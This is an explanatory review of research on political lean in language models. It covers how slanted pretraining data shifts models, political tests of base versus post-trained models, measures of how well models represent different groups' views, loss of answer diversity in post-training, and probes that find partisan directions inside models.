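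Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They assembled six corpora of similar size, one each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news sites and Reddit, and filtered out likely hate speech. They gave the models the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10, before and after the extra training. RoBERTa, which fills in blanks, supplied the missing verb in "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a response, and a separate program classified whether the response agreed with the statement.

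Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were far smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training on more text and making more passes through it did not push the model toward either end of the scale, because what the model had already learned limited the effect of the later text.

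The extra training affected how the models classified text as well as how they answered questionnaires. Feng and colleagues trained the slanted versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions trained on left-leaning text tended to be better at spotting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text at spotting attacks on men and white people. Most of these differences were only a point or two. Each kind was also less likely to flag misinformation from outlets that shared its leaning.

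In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of slant on a larger model. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese text. One version was trained on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media covering the same topics and dates, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web text. All three then went through the same English-language post-training.

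After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of the model's answers to Chinese questions about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that it is a democracy, while the version trained on random web text replied that it is an autocracy. Because the two sets of news articles matched in topic and date, the difference in their effects must come from how they were written.

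Waight and colleagues also found extensive overlap with state-coordinated text in 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus. For some political leaders and institutions, the figure reached almost 24 percent. A viewpoint can therefore be rare in a corpus as a whole but still supply much of the training text on one subject.

The two experiments show that slanted text can cause a slant in the model. They don't show how much of an English-language model's left lean comes from the ratios that Ceron and colleagues measured. In both experiments the new text came at the end of pretraining, and Llama 2's earlier training data included little Chinese text to offset it. Neither team rebalanced a full pretraining corpus and trained a model on it from scratch.

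### What base models answer when asked

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On most of the tests, the chat models scored left of center but the base models did not. Rozado calls the base-model result inconclusive. On average, 42 percent of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11 percent for the chat models, although the prompts urged them to choose one of the allowed answers. The automatic grader that matched each response to an answer agreed with Rozado's own reading 56 percent of the time for base models and 93 percent for chat models.

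Incoherent answers tend to produce a score near the center. Suppose a test has 20 statements, and agreement is the left-wing answer to ten of them and the right-wing answer to the other ten. A model that answers at random will score zero on average, and one that always says no will score exactly zero. The base version of OLMo did the latter in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), answering no to all 1,222 questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also warns that answers that ignore the content of the statements produce scores near the center of the Political Compass.

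When some of a model's answers are random, its measured lean is smaller than the lean of its coherent answers. For example, a model whose coherent answers are 65 percent left and 35 percent right has a lean of 30 points. If 40 percent of its recorded answers are random and split evenly between left and right, the overall split becomes 59 to 41 and the measured lean falls to 18 points.

An average near zero can also hide large swings from one prompt to another. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) paired political statements with versions that reversed their meaning, so that agreeing with both would cancel out. The four base models it tested scored around zero, with wide margins of error. But the base version of Llama 2 7B came out moderately left when the prompt began "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right when it began "Please respond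 to the provided statement".

Rozado later compared base and chat models in ways that do not require choosing from a list. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combines four methods:

- It compares the models' wording with phrases typical of Democrats and Republicans in Congress.
- It classifies the policy recommendations they write as left, centrist or right.
- It measures how positively they write about 290 public figures.
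- It gives them three political orientation tests.

The base models were again close to the center on the tests, but they leaned mildly left by the other three methods. All of them scored as less biased than the least biased chat model. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers may explain why the tests disagree with the other methods. He warns that incoherent writing may also weaken the lean those methods detect. He acknowledges, too, that phrases favored by Democrats, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget", which would skew the comparison with Congress.

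The best evidence that base models really are centrist comes from Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They asked the base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B policy questions from a large US voter survey, repeating each question five times with the answer options in each order. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always picked the first option. The other three usually gave the same answer in both orders. These three scored near the middle of the American electorate, except that Llama fell between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. After post-training, all three were close to strong Democrats, and the researchers conclude that the partisan lean does not come mainly from pretraining data.

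That conclusion seems to contradict Ceron and colleagues, but the two teams' measurements are easier to reconcile than their interpretations. Both teams found weaker positions in base models than in post-trained ones, and Aldahoul and colleagues allow that post-training may have amplified a lean instead of creating it. The base models Aldahoul and colleagues tested also gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. This could reflect a real mixture of views, but a model that supported almost every proposal would produce a similar mix and still pass the check on the order of the options. A mild left lean in base models, partly hidden by poor answers, fits most of the results.

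### The lean on each issue

An average over all political text hides large differences between subjects. Counts from Ceron and colleagues for two of the pretraining corpora give the following shares for the left-leaning side, among documents that took a side:

| Issue | Left-leaning side | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | For | 79% | 77% |
| Civil rights and minority protections | For | 76% | 75% |
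| Free markets and deregulation | Against | 74% | 73% |
| Budget cuts and spending restraint | Against | 71% | 73% |
| Larger welfare state | For | 68% | 68% |
| International cooperation and trade | For | 61% | 59% |
| Law and order | Against | 57% | 58% |
| Limits on immigration | Against | 54% | 54% |

The left-leaning side has at least a two-to-one majority on the first five issues, so it is fair to call it the dominant viewpoint in this text. The sides are nearly even on immigration. The small majority against law-and-order policies may not be real, since the classifier's precision on that issue was only 69 percent.

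The base models mostly follow this pattern. OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 each had a statistically clear stance on six of the eight issues, and Pythia on four. Pythia slightly favored limits on immigration, the issue on which its training text is most evenly split. The leanings of finished models vary by issue in a similar way. Aldahoul and colleagues tested 43, and most were to the left of strong Democrats on climate, health care, welfare and government spending, but between the two parties on immigration, taxes and gun control. Post-training also shaped those models, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

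The table has no row for gun laws, and the overall ratios may be misleading for them. In The Pile and Dolmino 3, a topic centered on police and firearms was among the twenty most common in right-leaning documents but not in left-leaning ones. Either corpus could therefore give a base model more text from opponents of gun control than from supporters, even though the corpus leans left overall.

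## Whether a model can speak equally well for each side

With the right prompt, a model may be able to argue for stricter gun laws even if opponents of gun control wrote most of its training text on guns. Researchers measure this ability by telling a model to speak for a group and comparing its answers with the group's own.

A model told to speak for gun owners can lack information about their views. It can also caricature them, for instance by giving every gun owner the opinions of the most committed activists. Or it can be capable of describing their views accurately but refuse to do so. Training on more text by gun owners might supply the missing information, but it would not remove a refusal learned in post-training. All three failures can produce the same low score, so a score alone rarely shows which one occurred.

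### Matching a group's survey answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. The polls show the answers of 60 groups of Americans, including Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 or over. The researchers put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability a model gave to each answer, rather than a single choice, so they could compare it with the percentage of a group that chose that answer.

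Their score counts how far apart the answers are. If everyone in a group says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is closer than one that says "not at all". The Wasserstein distance, *W*, captures this as the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one step costs 1. With *N* possible answers, the score is:

*alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]*

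A score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a question asks how much stricter gun laws would reduce mass shootings, with answers from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("not at all"). Among gun owners, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent choose answers 1 to 4, respectively. A model that always answers 4 gives their most common answer. To match the gun owners' distribution, 30 percent of its answers would have to move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three steps. That makes *W* = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

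A model that guesses at random gives each answer 25 percent of the time. Matching the gun owners means moving 15 percent of the answers three steps and 5 percent one step, so *W* is 0.5 and the alignment is about 0.83. Random guessing therefore scores higher than always giving the group's most common answer.

This quirk may have affected the published scores. Of the nine models, OpenAI's base model ada had the highest alignment with every ideological and income group in the study's detailed breakdown. But when Santurkar and colleagues told the models to speak for particular groups, the others generally moved closer to the group and ada did not. A model that spread its answers almost evenly, whatever the prompt, would produce both results.

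That steering test used 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. The researchers tried identifying the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, through a short biography, and by telling the model to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever method worked best, which favors the models, but the gains were still modest. Most models improved by about the same amount for every group, so the groups they had matched poorly before steering were still behind the others afterward.

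Refusal explains little of this gap, because the models rarely chose the option to decline, in some cases only 1 or 2 percent of the time. Caricature explains more of it, at least for text-davinci-003, the most heavily post-trained of OpenAI's models in the study. Without instructions to speak for a group, it typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 percent. Real Democrats disagree more than that, but a tester who compared only the most common answers would have judged the model highly representative of them.

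### What newer models get right and wrong

All nine of those models are obsolete, but later work suggests that the problem persists. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) reports that Meister and colleagues (2025) found models generally more accurate when they describe a population's opinions directly than when their own sampled answers have to reproduce them. For example, a model might correctly report that 40 percent of gun owners hold some opinion, yet produce a caricature by expressing that opinion nearly every time it plays a gun owner.

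*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compares models' feedback on proposed US regulations with comments from the public, a harder comparison than a survey. US agencies invite these comments before making a regulation final. The researchers collected 42.3 million of them, from companies, advocacy groups, unions and individuals, and asked models how a proposed rule should change. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched anything in the human comments.

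The match also depended on who was commenting. Overlap reached 68 percent of the claims made by government commenters but fell as low as 26 percent for labor unions. Telling models to adopt a persona did not remove the skew. The models' criticisms were general, with fewer citations and less personal experience than people's.

Some of that gap may reflect missing facts rather than a missing viewpoint. A union's comment might describe conditions at one warehouse that nobody had written about before, and a model could understand the union's position without being able to supply that detail. Either way, an agency that used a model to anticipate public reaction would hear less of what unions had to say.

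### The ideological Turing test

Comparisons based on surveys and comment databases use a formula, while an ideological Turing test relies on human judgment. The test, which Anthropic wants Claude to pass, is whether people who hold a view would accept an outsider's statement of it as one of their own. According to Matuschak's *Ideological Turing test*, the economist Bryan Caplan coined the term in response to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can talk coherently about the conservative view.

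In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) measured how well people could argue for the side they opposed. They recruited 600 people on opposite sides of three issues: veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing which side the writers were on. A writer passed if raters who held the opposing view agreed with the imitation at least as much as with reasons from people who shared that view. Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three issues.

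A test that rates agreement is easier to pass with bland statements. Most meat-eaters would agree with "I like the taste of meat", whoever wrote it. The researchers also removed sarcastic and insulting remarks before the rating, so a writer who mocked the other side could still pass.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a version of the test in which readers tried to tell real party members from impostors. In 2019, 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, and about half of them pretended to belong to the opposing one. The 746 readers did no better than chance, even when judging statements supposedly written by members of their own party. A statistical model was right about 70 percent of the time, so the real and fake statements differed in ways that readers missed.

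If ordinary partisans can pass this test, a model that passes it has not achieved much. A paragraph gives an impostor few chances to make a mistake, and a reader of the study objected that a real Turing test would allow follow-up questions. The result may also depend on the topic. The article cites work by Mike Yeomans, who found that people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

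Both studies tested people. Readers may also reject a model's statement because it sounds like a machine wrote it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants could tell human justifications of moral choices from those of language models more often than chance, though less than 75 percent of the time. UC San Diego reports that judges in live chats took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time when it had a persona prompt, and much less often without one. A gun owner might therefore recognize that a model wrote an essay and still agree with every argument in it.

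Brand and colleagues' method avoids this problem because their raters never guess who wrote a statement. To apply it to a model, a tester could have gun owners rate statements from three sources: the model, other gun owners, and gun-control supporters imitating gun owners. Comparing the ratings of the model's and the imitators' statements would show whether the model understands gun owners any better than their opponents do.

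### Covering the topics but missing the perspectives

A model could pass such a test with one convincing statement for a group and still lack most of the variety of views within it. Some gun owners hunt and favor background checks, while others distrust the police and want no restrictions. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) measured this variety in book reviews, where opinions differ but rarely follow party lines.

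For each of 100 books, the researchers split 1,000 human reviews into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Each group represents a topic, such as the pace of the plot. They then sorted the reviews into five clusters, each representing a whole perspective, based on how often each review mentioned each topic. Finally, they counted how many of these topics and perspectives appeared in 100 reviews by each model. Under persona prompting, the model wrote each review as a different imaginary person.

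| Source of reviews | Topics, plain prompt | Topics, personas | Whole perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3% | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 65.5% | 50.4% |

A separate sample of human reviews covered 97.6 percent of the perspectives. When given personas, Gemini covered nearly all the topics, but its reviews of a typical book still fell into only one or two of the five clusters.

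The last two columns rank the models in exactly opposite orders. One possible reason is that reviews that mention every topic resemble one another, so a hundred of them would cover all the topics but express a single perspective. Length could also contribute, because the researchers counted how often each topic came up. If a model's reviews were longer than people's, that alone might make them cluster together.

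*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that clustering can draw brittle boundaries and that the results depend on the software that represents the text. But star ratings, which involve no clustering, also varied less for the models with personas, with standard deviations of 0.69 to 0.98 stars, compared with 1.30 for humans.

Yang and colleagues compared individual responses instead of clusters. Their *coverage* is the share of human responses that have a similar model response, and their *in-boundary rate* is the share of model responses that resemble some human response. In their example, people suggest four uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using it as a lash. Coverage is three out of four, because the model's cattle response matches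 two human ones, and the in-boundary rate is two out of three.

They applied these measures to five open models on two creativity tests and on Harry Potter fan fiction. More than 94 percent of the models' responses were within the human range, but they covered only 35 to 47 percent of the human responses. Responses from new samples of people covered 88 to 89 percent. The gap was largest for unusual responses. Raising the temperature increased coverage but also produced more responses unlike anything people wrote.

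The size of the gap depends on how similar two responses must be to count as a match. On the rope-type task, the models' coverage ranged from 21 percent of the human figure under a strict definition to 60 percent under a loose one. These are small models doing creative tasks, so the numbers do not transfer to politics. If the same pattern holds there, a model speaking for gun owners would give plausible opinions but leave out the less common ones.

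Such omissions may arise partly because models have trouble telling related views apart. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 762 opinions about 100 topics from the debate site Kialo. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion as five longer arguments in the style of Reddit comments, and the models had to match an argument to the original opinion. The best model chose an opinion on the correct side 95 percent of the time, about the same as people, but it chose the exact opinion only 85 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for people. When an argument against a trophy-hunting ban mentioned conservation funds and local communities, for example, models confused "helps conservation efforts" with "benefits local communities".

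When the models had to count the opinions in a passage, they made the opposite mistake, often treating two phrasings of one opinion as two. The best model counted correctly 36 percent of the time and people 44 percent, which suggests that human readers also find it hard to tell where one opinion ends and another begins. Models also misjudged which side a passage favored when its arguments began with a concession. That could matter for anyone who uses a model to summarize a debate, since careful writers often concede a point before they disagree.

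### Views a model will not voice

Testing for refusal is different because it requires pushing a model toward positions it would not take by default. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) measured the range of positions a model will voice, which they call its Political Overton Window. They asked 27 models for essays on the statements of the Political Compass Test, first with no role and then in eight extreme roles, such as a right-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how much each essay agreed with the statement. Each role's ratings give a point on the compass, and the window is the percentage of the compass's area that the points cover.

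The windows ranged from 0.3 percent of the map for Claude 2.1 to 67.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model's default position is a poor predictor of the size of its window. GPT-5 mini's default was far to the left and socially liberal, but its window covered 62.5 percent of the map. DeepSeek-R1's default was near the center, and its window covered only 1.3 percent. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a model's position, the width of its window and its coverage of both sides as separate properties, and note that models with higher OvertonScores tend to score lower on political neutrality.

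Most of the models that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi tested took positions further left and more liberal when a role called for it. Few reached extreme authoritarian positions, or ones that combined free markets with social liberalism. The researchers describe the models as "unwilling or unable" to present such views. Their method cannot distinguish between the two, because a model's measured position is less extreme both when its essay declines the role and when its essay argues the role badly.

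Some points near the center may not represent opinions, as with the base models' incoherent answers. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same default position, 0.4 on the economic axis and 2.4 on the social axis, which the study labels authoritarian. This is most likely because the scoring puts a model at that point when most of its essays are neutral or missing.

Asking about the same view in two ways can help separate refusal from ignorance. A tester could ask a model to write as a right-wing authoritarian, then ask it to describe for a reference book what right-wing authoritarians believe and why. A detailed and accurate description would show that the model knows the view, so a weak first-person essay would suggest reluctance or caricature. If both were vague, ignorance would be the more likely cause.

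A model that agrees to argue for both sides may still argue better for one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models had to defend an assigned position under questioning from a judge. They were more persuasive when they already favored that position. However, the study's prompts cast a language model as the judge, and a judge that shared the debater's lean might find the same arguments stronger. Paired requests test for this difference in quality more directly.

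## What post-training does to the range of views

A base model asked the same question about gun laws five times may give five different one-sided answers. The assistant built from it is more likely to give nearly the same answer each time, and that answer may set out both sides. Whether post-training has narrowed the range of views depends on whether one counts them across the answers or within each one.

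### From several answers to one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, measured this change with 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics. They drew five answers per question from the base version of Llama 2 7B and five from the chat version, and GPT-4 labeled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no, while most of the chat model's answers presented both sides.

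The researchers also used entropy to measure how much the labels varied across the five answers. Three "yes" answers and two "no" answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while five "both" answers have an entropy of 0. The chat model's entropy was much lower. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, it had lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped useful content. GPT-4 rated how much of the information in a base answer the chat answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. But the results they plot for this test come from a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is, so they provide little evidence about political arguments.

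They also found that the base model could imitate the chat model without further training. Given a few worked examples and a short summary of the chat model's answer, it wrote answers that shared almost as many words with the chat model's as the chat model's own answers shared with one another. On the controversial questions, the overlap was 0.31 against 0.36, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The summary supplied much of the content, which made imitation easier, but the result still fits the idea that post-training selects a way of answering that the base model already had.

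The "both" label is a weak measure of balance. An answer that gives gun-control supporters six sentences and their opponents one would count as "both". One question asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and presenting both sides may be worse than a plain no. Length matters too, because the chat model's answers averaged 412 words and the base model's 37, so the chat model had far more room to include a second view.

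Five samples are also too few to reveal rare views reliably. If a position appears in 5 percent of a base model's answers, five samples will miss it 77 percent of the time, so its removal by post-training would usually go unnoticed. Lake and colleagues found no sign that post-training systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they warn against extending that finding to a wider range of high-stakes settings.

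### Less variety, and what went missing

Newer work confirms that answers become more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed OLMo 3 7B through post-training, since its developers publish a copy of the model after every stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version reasons step by step before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

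| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think probably lost so much variety at the first stage because its example answers came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. Versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of the variety but performed much worse on many tasks. Turning off Think's step-by-step reasoning did not restore the variety.

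Some of the steepest losses of variety were on prompts about contested values. Think lost 78 percent of its variety on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes such topics. Lake and colleagues' account also predicts this drop, so it is not strong evidence against them. If a model switches from one-sided answers to two-sided ones, its answers will resemble one another more, even though each contains more views.

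A second measure checks whether pairs of answers contradict each other. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, but Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence. They acknowledge that none of their measures shows which perspectives disappear.

They tried to separate harmful losses of variety from useful ones by checking how much variety remained among correct answers alone. On one programming test, less than 10 percent of the loss was narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from removing wrong ones. On a test of following instructions, 83 percent was narrowing among correct answers. They conclude that Lake and colleagues and their critics "are right, in task-dependent proportions". However, all six tasks in this analysis have answers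 that a program can check, so the method can't separate harmful from useful losses in views on gun laws.

A view can also survive post-training but become less prominent in a model's answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) therefore tracks each topic's prominence before and after post-training. It also cites Röttger and colleagues, who found that models from different providers have a similar political bias. If so, users cannot easily offset one model's bias by switching to another, the market-level remedy that Fisher and colleagues proposed.

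### How often models choose "neutral"

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compared base and post-trained models using politicians' posts on X. The models had to identify the position a post expressed and then choose "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". The researchers repeated each question in five wordings. Neutral answers became more common in all three model families:

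| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Post-training seems to make models more likely to stay out of a dispute. But even when offered "neutral" as an option, the post-trained models chose something else at least 78 percent of the time. Choosing "neutral" shows only that a model did not take a side, because the format does not let it present either side.

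The neutral answers were not very stable. Gemma's answers to the five wordings agreed 60.8 percent of the time before post-training and 49.5 percent after. When Osman and colleagues left out "neutral" and "not sure", agreement was about 68 percent for both versions. So the post-trained Gemma was no more likely to contradict itself, but it often took a side under one wording and stayed neutral under another.

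### Training on one side only

These comparisons involve finished models, whose developers changed many things at once. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, isolated the effect of one-sided training. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, whose two answers express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one value and tested them during training. They covered six pairs of values and trained toward each side of every pair.

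After a small part of the first pass through the training data, the models chose the favored value by default on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. This was the intended effect, but the models also became worse at expressing the other value on request. Eventually they picked the answer that fit the favored value even when the prompt told them to follow the other one.

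To distinguish inability from refusal, Dierking and colleagues described a value and asked the model which of two answers expressed it, so that the model had to recognize the view without adopting it. Recognition fell at about the same rate as the ability to follow instructions. Refusal, where a model recognized the right answer but would not give it, explained only a small share of the failures, so the researchers attribute most of the loss to inability.

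A question counted as recognized only if the model matched both values to the right answers, which random guessing would achieve about a quarter of the time. By the end of training, Llama's score was near zero, and a model that had merely lost the knowledge should do better than that. More likely, it had learned to pick one kind of answer so strongly that it did so even when the question called for another.

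Two other findings support this reading. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, though they lost this ability too with further training. When Dierking and colleagues gave the final Llama models a little extra training on recognition questions, both recognition and the ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90 percent on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. This fast recovery suggests that the models still had much of the knowledge, although the extra training may have retaught some of it.

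The experiment shows what one-sided training can do. Dierking and colleagues do not present it as representative of commercial models, whose training mixes many goals. Training a model to describe both sides of the gun debate gives it practice at recognizing both, while training it always to recommend stricter laws might cause the losses seen in the experiment.

### How a probe finds a political direction

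If a model can retain knowledge that its answers no longer show, researchers have to examine the network as well as the answers. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) did this in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, using linear probes on three small post-trained models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B.

They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians, the members of the 2019–2021 Congress plus the president. Political scientists have scored all of these politicians from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. As the model processed a prompt, the researchers recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. A separate probe for each head then predicted the politician's score:

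*predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ*

The *x* values are the head's activations, and the *θ* values are weights that the probe learns from the scores of the politicians in its training set. If a head had only two activations, with weights of 0.4 and −0.2, activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would give 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, a conservative score, while −1 and 1 would give −0.6, a liberal one. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a given set of activations lies.

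Kim and colleagues tested each probe on politicians it had not seen. The best probe in each model ranked them in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.86. When they shuffled the scores among the politicians as a control, the correlation was about 0.15. Nonlinear probes did no better overall.

Party membership could account for most of that success. If two parties are the same size and every member of one is more liberal than every member of the other, a probe that separates the parties perfectly but ranks members at random within each will have a correlation of 0.75. The actual correlations are higher, so the probes probably also captured some differences within parties, but these correlations are weaker evidence of a fine-grained scale than they first appear.

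The researchers combined the 32 best probes from each model and applied them, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes were not just picking up politicians' names. Adding the probes' directions to the models' activations also made the models' essays more liberal or more conservative.

In one of their examples, Mistral wrote an essay on immigration, and a probe gave liberal readings during the arguments for it and conservative readings during the arguments against. This matters for the study of neutrality because it shows that a model can use the political direction throughout an essay that presents both sides.

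### A political direction before and after post-training

Kim and colleagues studied only post-trained models, so they could not say what post-training had changed. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained (Instruct) versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the Instruct model, then trained a probe to tell Republican from Democratic authors using the model's internal state at layer 18 of 32. On tweets not used in training, the probe gave a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one 93.5 percent of the time. The average score was 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic tweets.

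Next, Tam gave both models 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be", and scored each model's internal state with the same probe. Some prompts were about history or science, and a few had nothing to do with politics. The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753, while the Instruct model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.4.

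The text also changed. The base model finished a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, by praising free enterprise and limited government in the foundation's own voice. It continued a sentence about the ACLU, a civil liberties group, with "We work to ensure". The Instruct model described both organizations from the outside and listed their positions. According to Tam, this model wrote neutral text for all 84 prompts.

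Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state into a small number of "features" from a large dictionary. This one had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. To interpret a feature, Tam read the thirty tweets that activated it most. Five features had recognizable political content:

- attacks on Joe Biden
- support for progressive legislation
- Republican opposition to Democratic policies
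- crime and inflation
- social justice, especially abortion and guns

Some of these features were occasionally active in the base model. In the Instruct model, all five were at zero on all 84 prompts.

In a final experiment, Tam added the Biden feature or the progressive feature to the models' internal states while they wrote. On political prompts, the base model's text became more partisan in the matching direction, while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place while "severing the causal pathway from partisan geometry to output generation". On this view, the model's neutrality is a learned way of speaking that masks the partisan structure.

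### How well the evidence supports the mask

There is good evidence that post-training taught the model a way of speaking. The Instruct model used only 244 different features across the 84 prompts, compared with 706 in the base model, and most of the features it used on a given prompt differed from the base model's. One feature that was strong on nearly every prompt responds to numbered lists, cited sources and a formal tone, whatever the topic. The model also hedged about cooking, answering that the best way to prepare a steak is "a matter of personal preference". This looks like a general habit of giving cautious, organized answers, which produces balance when the topic is political.

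The narrowing of the scores is less informative. The base model's maximum of 1.253 came from one prompt, about the Heritage Foundation, which inflates the range. The standard deviation, a fairer comparison, fell from 0.235 to 0.07. Without the Heritage prompt the base model's figure would be about 0.20, so that prompt alone doesn't explain the narrowing. But the Instruct model begins a new reply instead of finishing the sentence, and its replies all start in a similar way. That alone might have made its internal states more alike.

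The scores are also hard to interpret, because on these prompts the probe does not simply measure how Republican the model is. The Instruct model's average was 0.169, about twice that of Republican tweets, yet its text was neutral. Tam attributes most of this to a constant of 0.114 in the autoencoder, which supposedly reflects where the average congressional tweet falls on the scale. But 0.114 is too high to be that average, which must lie between the two parties' published averages of −0.086 and 0.080.

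The larger problem is that the probe was trained on the Instruct model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan, and that such a reading would require a probe trained on the base model itself. The claim that post-training left a partisan structure intact requires knowing what that structure was beforehand. The base model's partisan completions make it likely that it had one, but the study does not show that it was the same as the Instruct model's.

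The five features that never activated in the Instruct model were rarely active in the base model either. Tam reports base-model activity for only two of them, one on a single prompt and the other on six, for a total of seven activations out of a possible 420. Three of the seven were on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The autoencoder also keeps only the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature at zero may still have been weakly present.

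The last experiment also doesn't prove that the link to the output is cut. It added single features on 12 prompts, and only two of those features were political. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), an earlier study of the same Instruct model, found that changes along the full partisan direction still affected the model's output, so at least part of the link survives. Tam accepts this and takes it as a sign that the neutrality is fragile, but it fits poorly with the word "severing". The results suggest that post-training made the link weaker or harder to trigger.

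A single direction may also miss much of what the model represents. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that analyses along one axis can confuse separate political concepts. A libertarian who opposes both gun control and drug laws, for example, has no obvious place on an axis between Republican and Democratic tweets.

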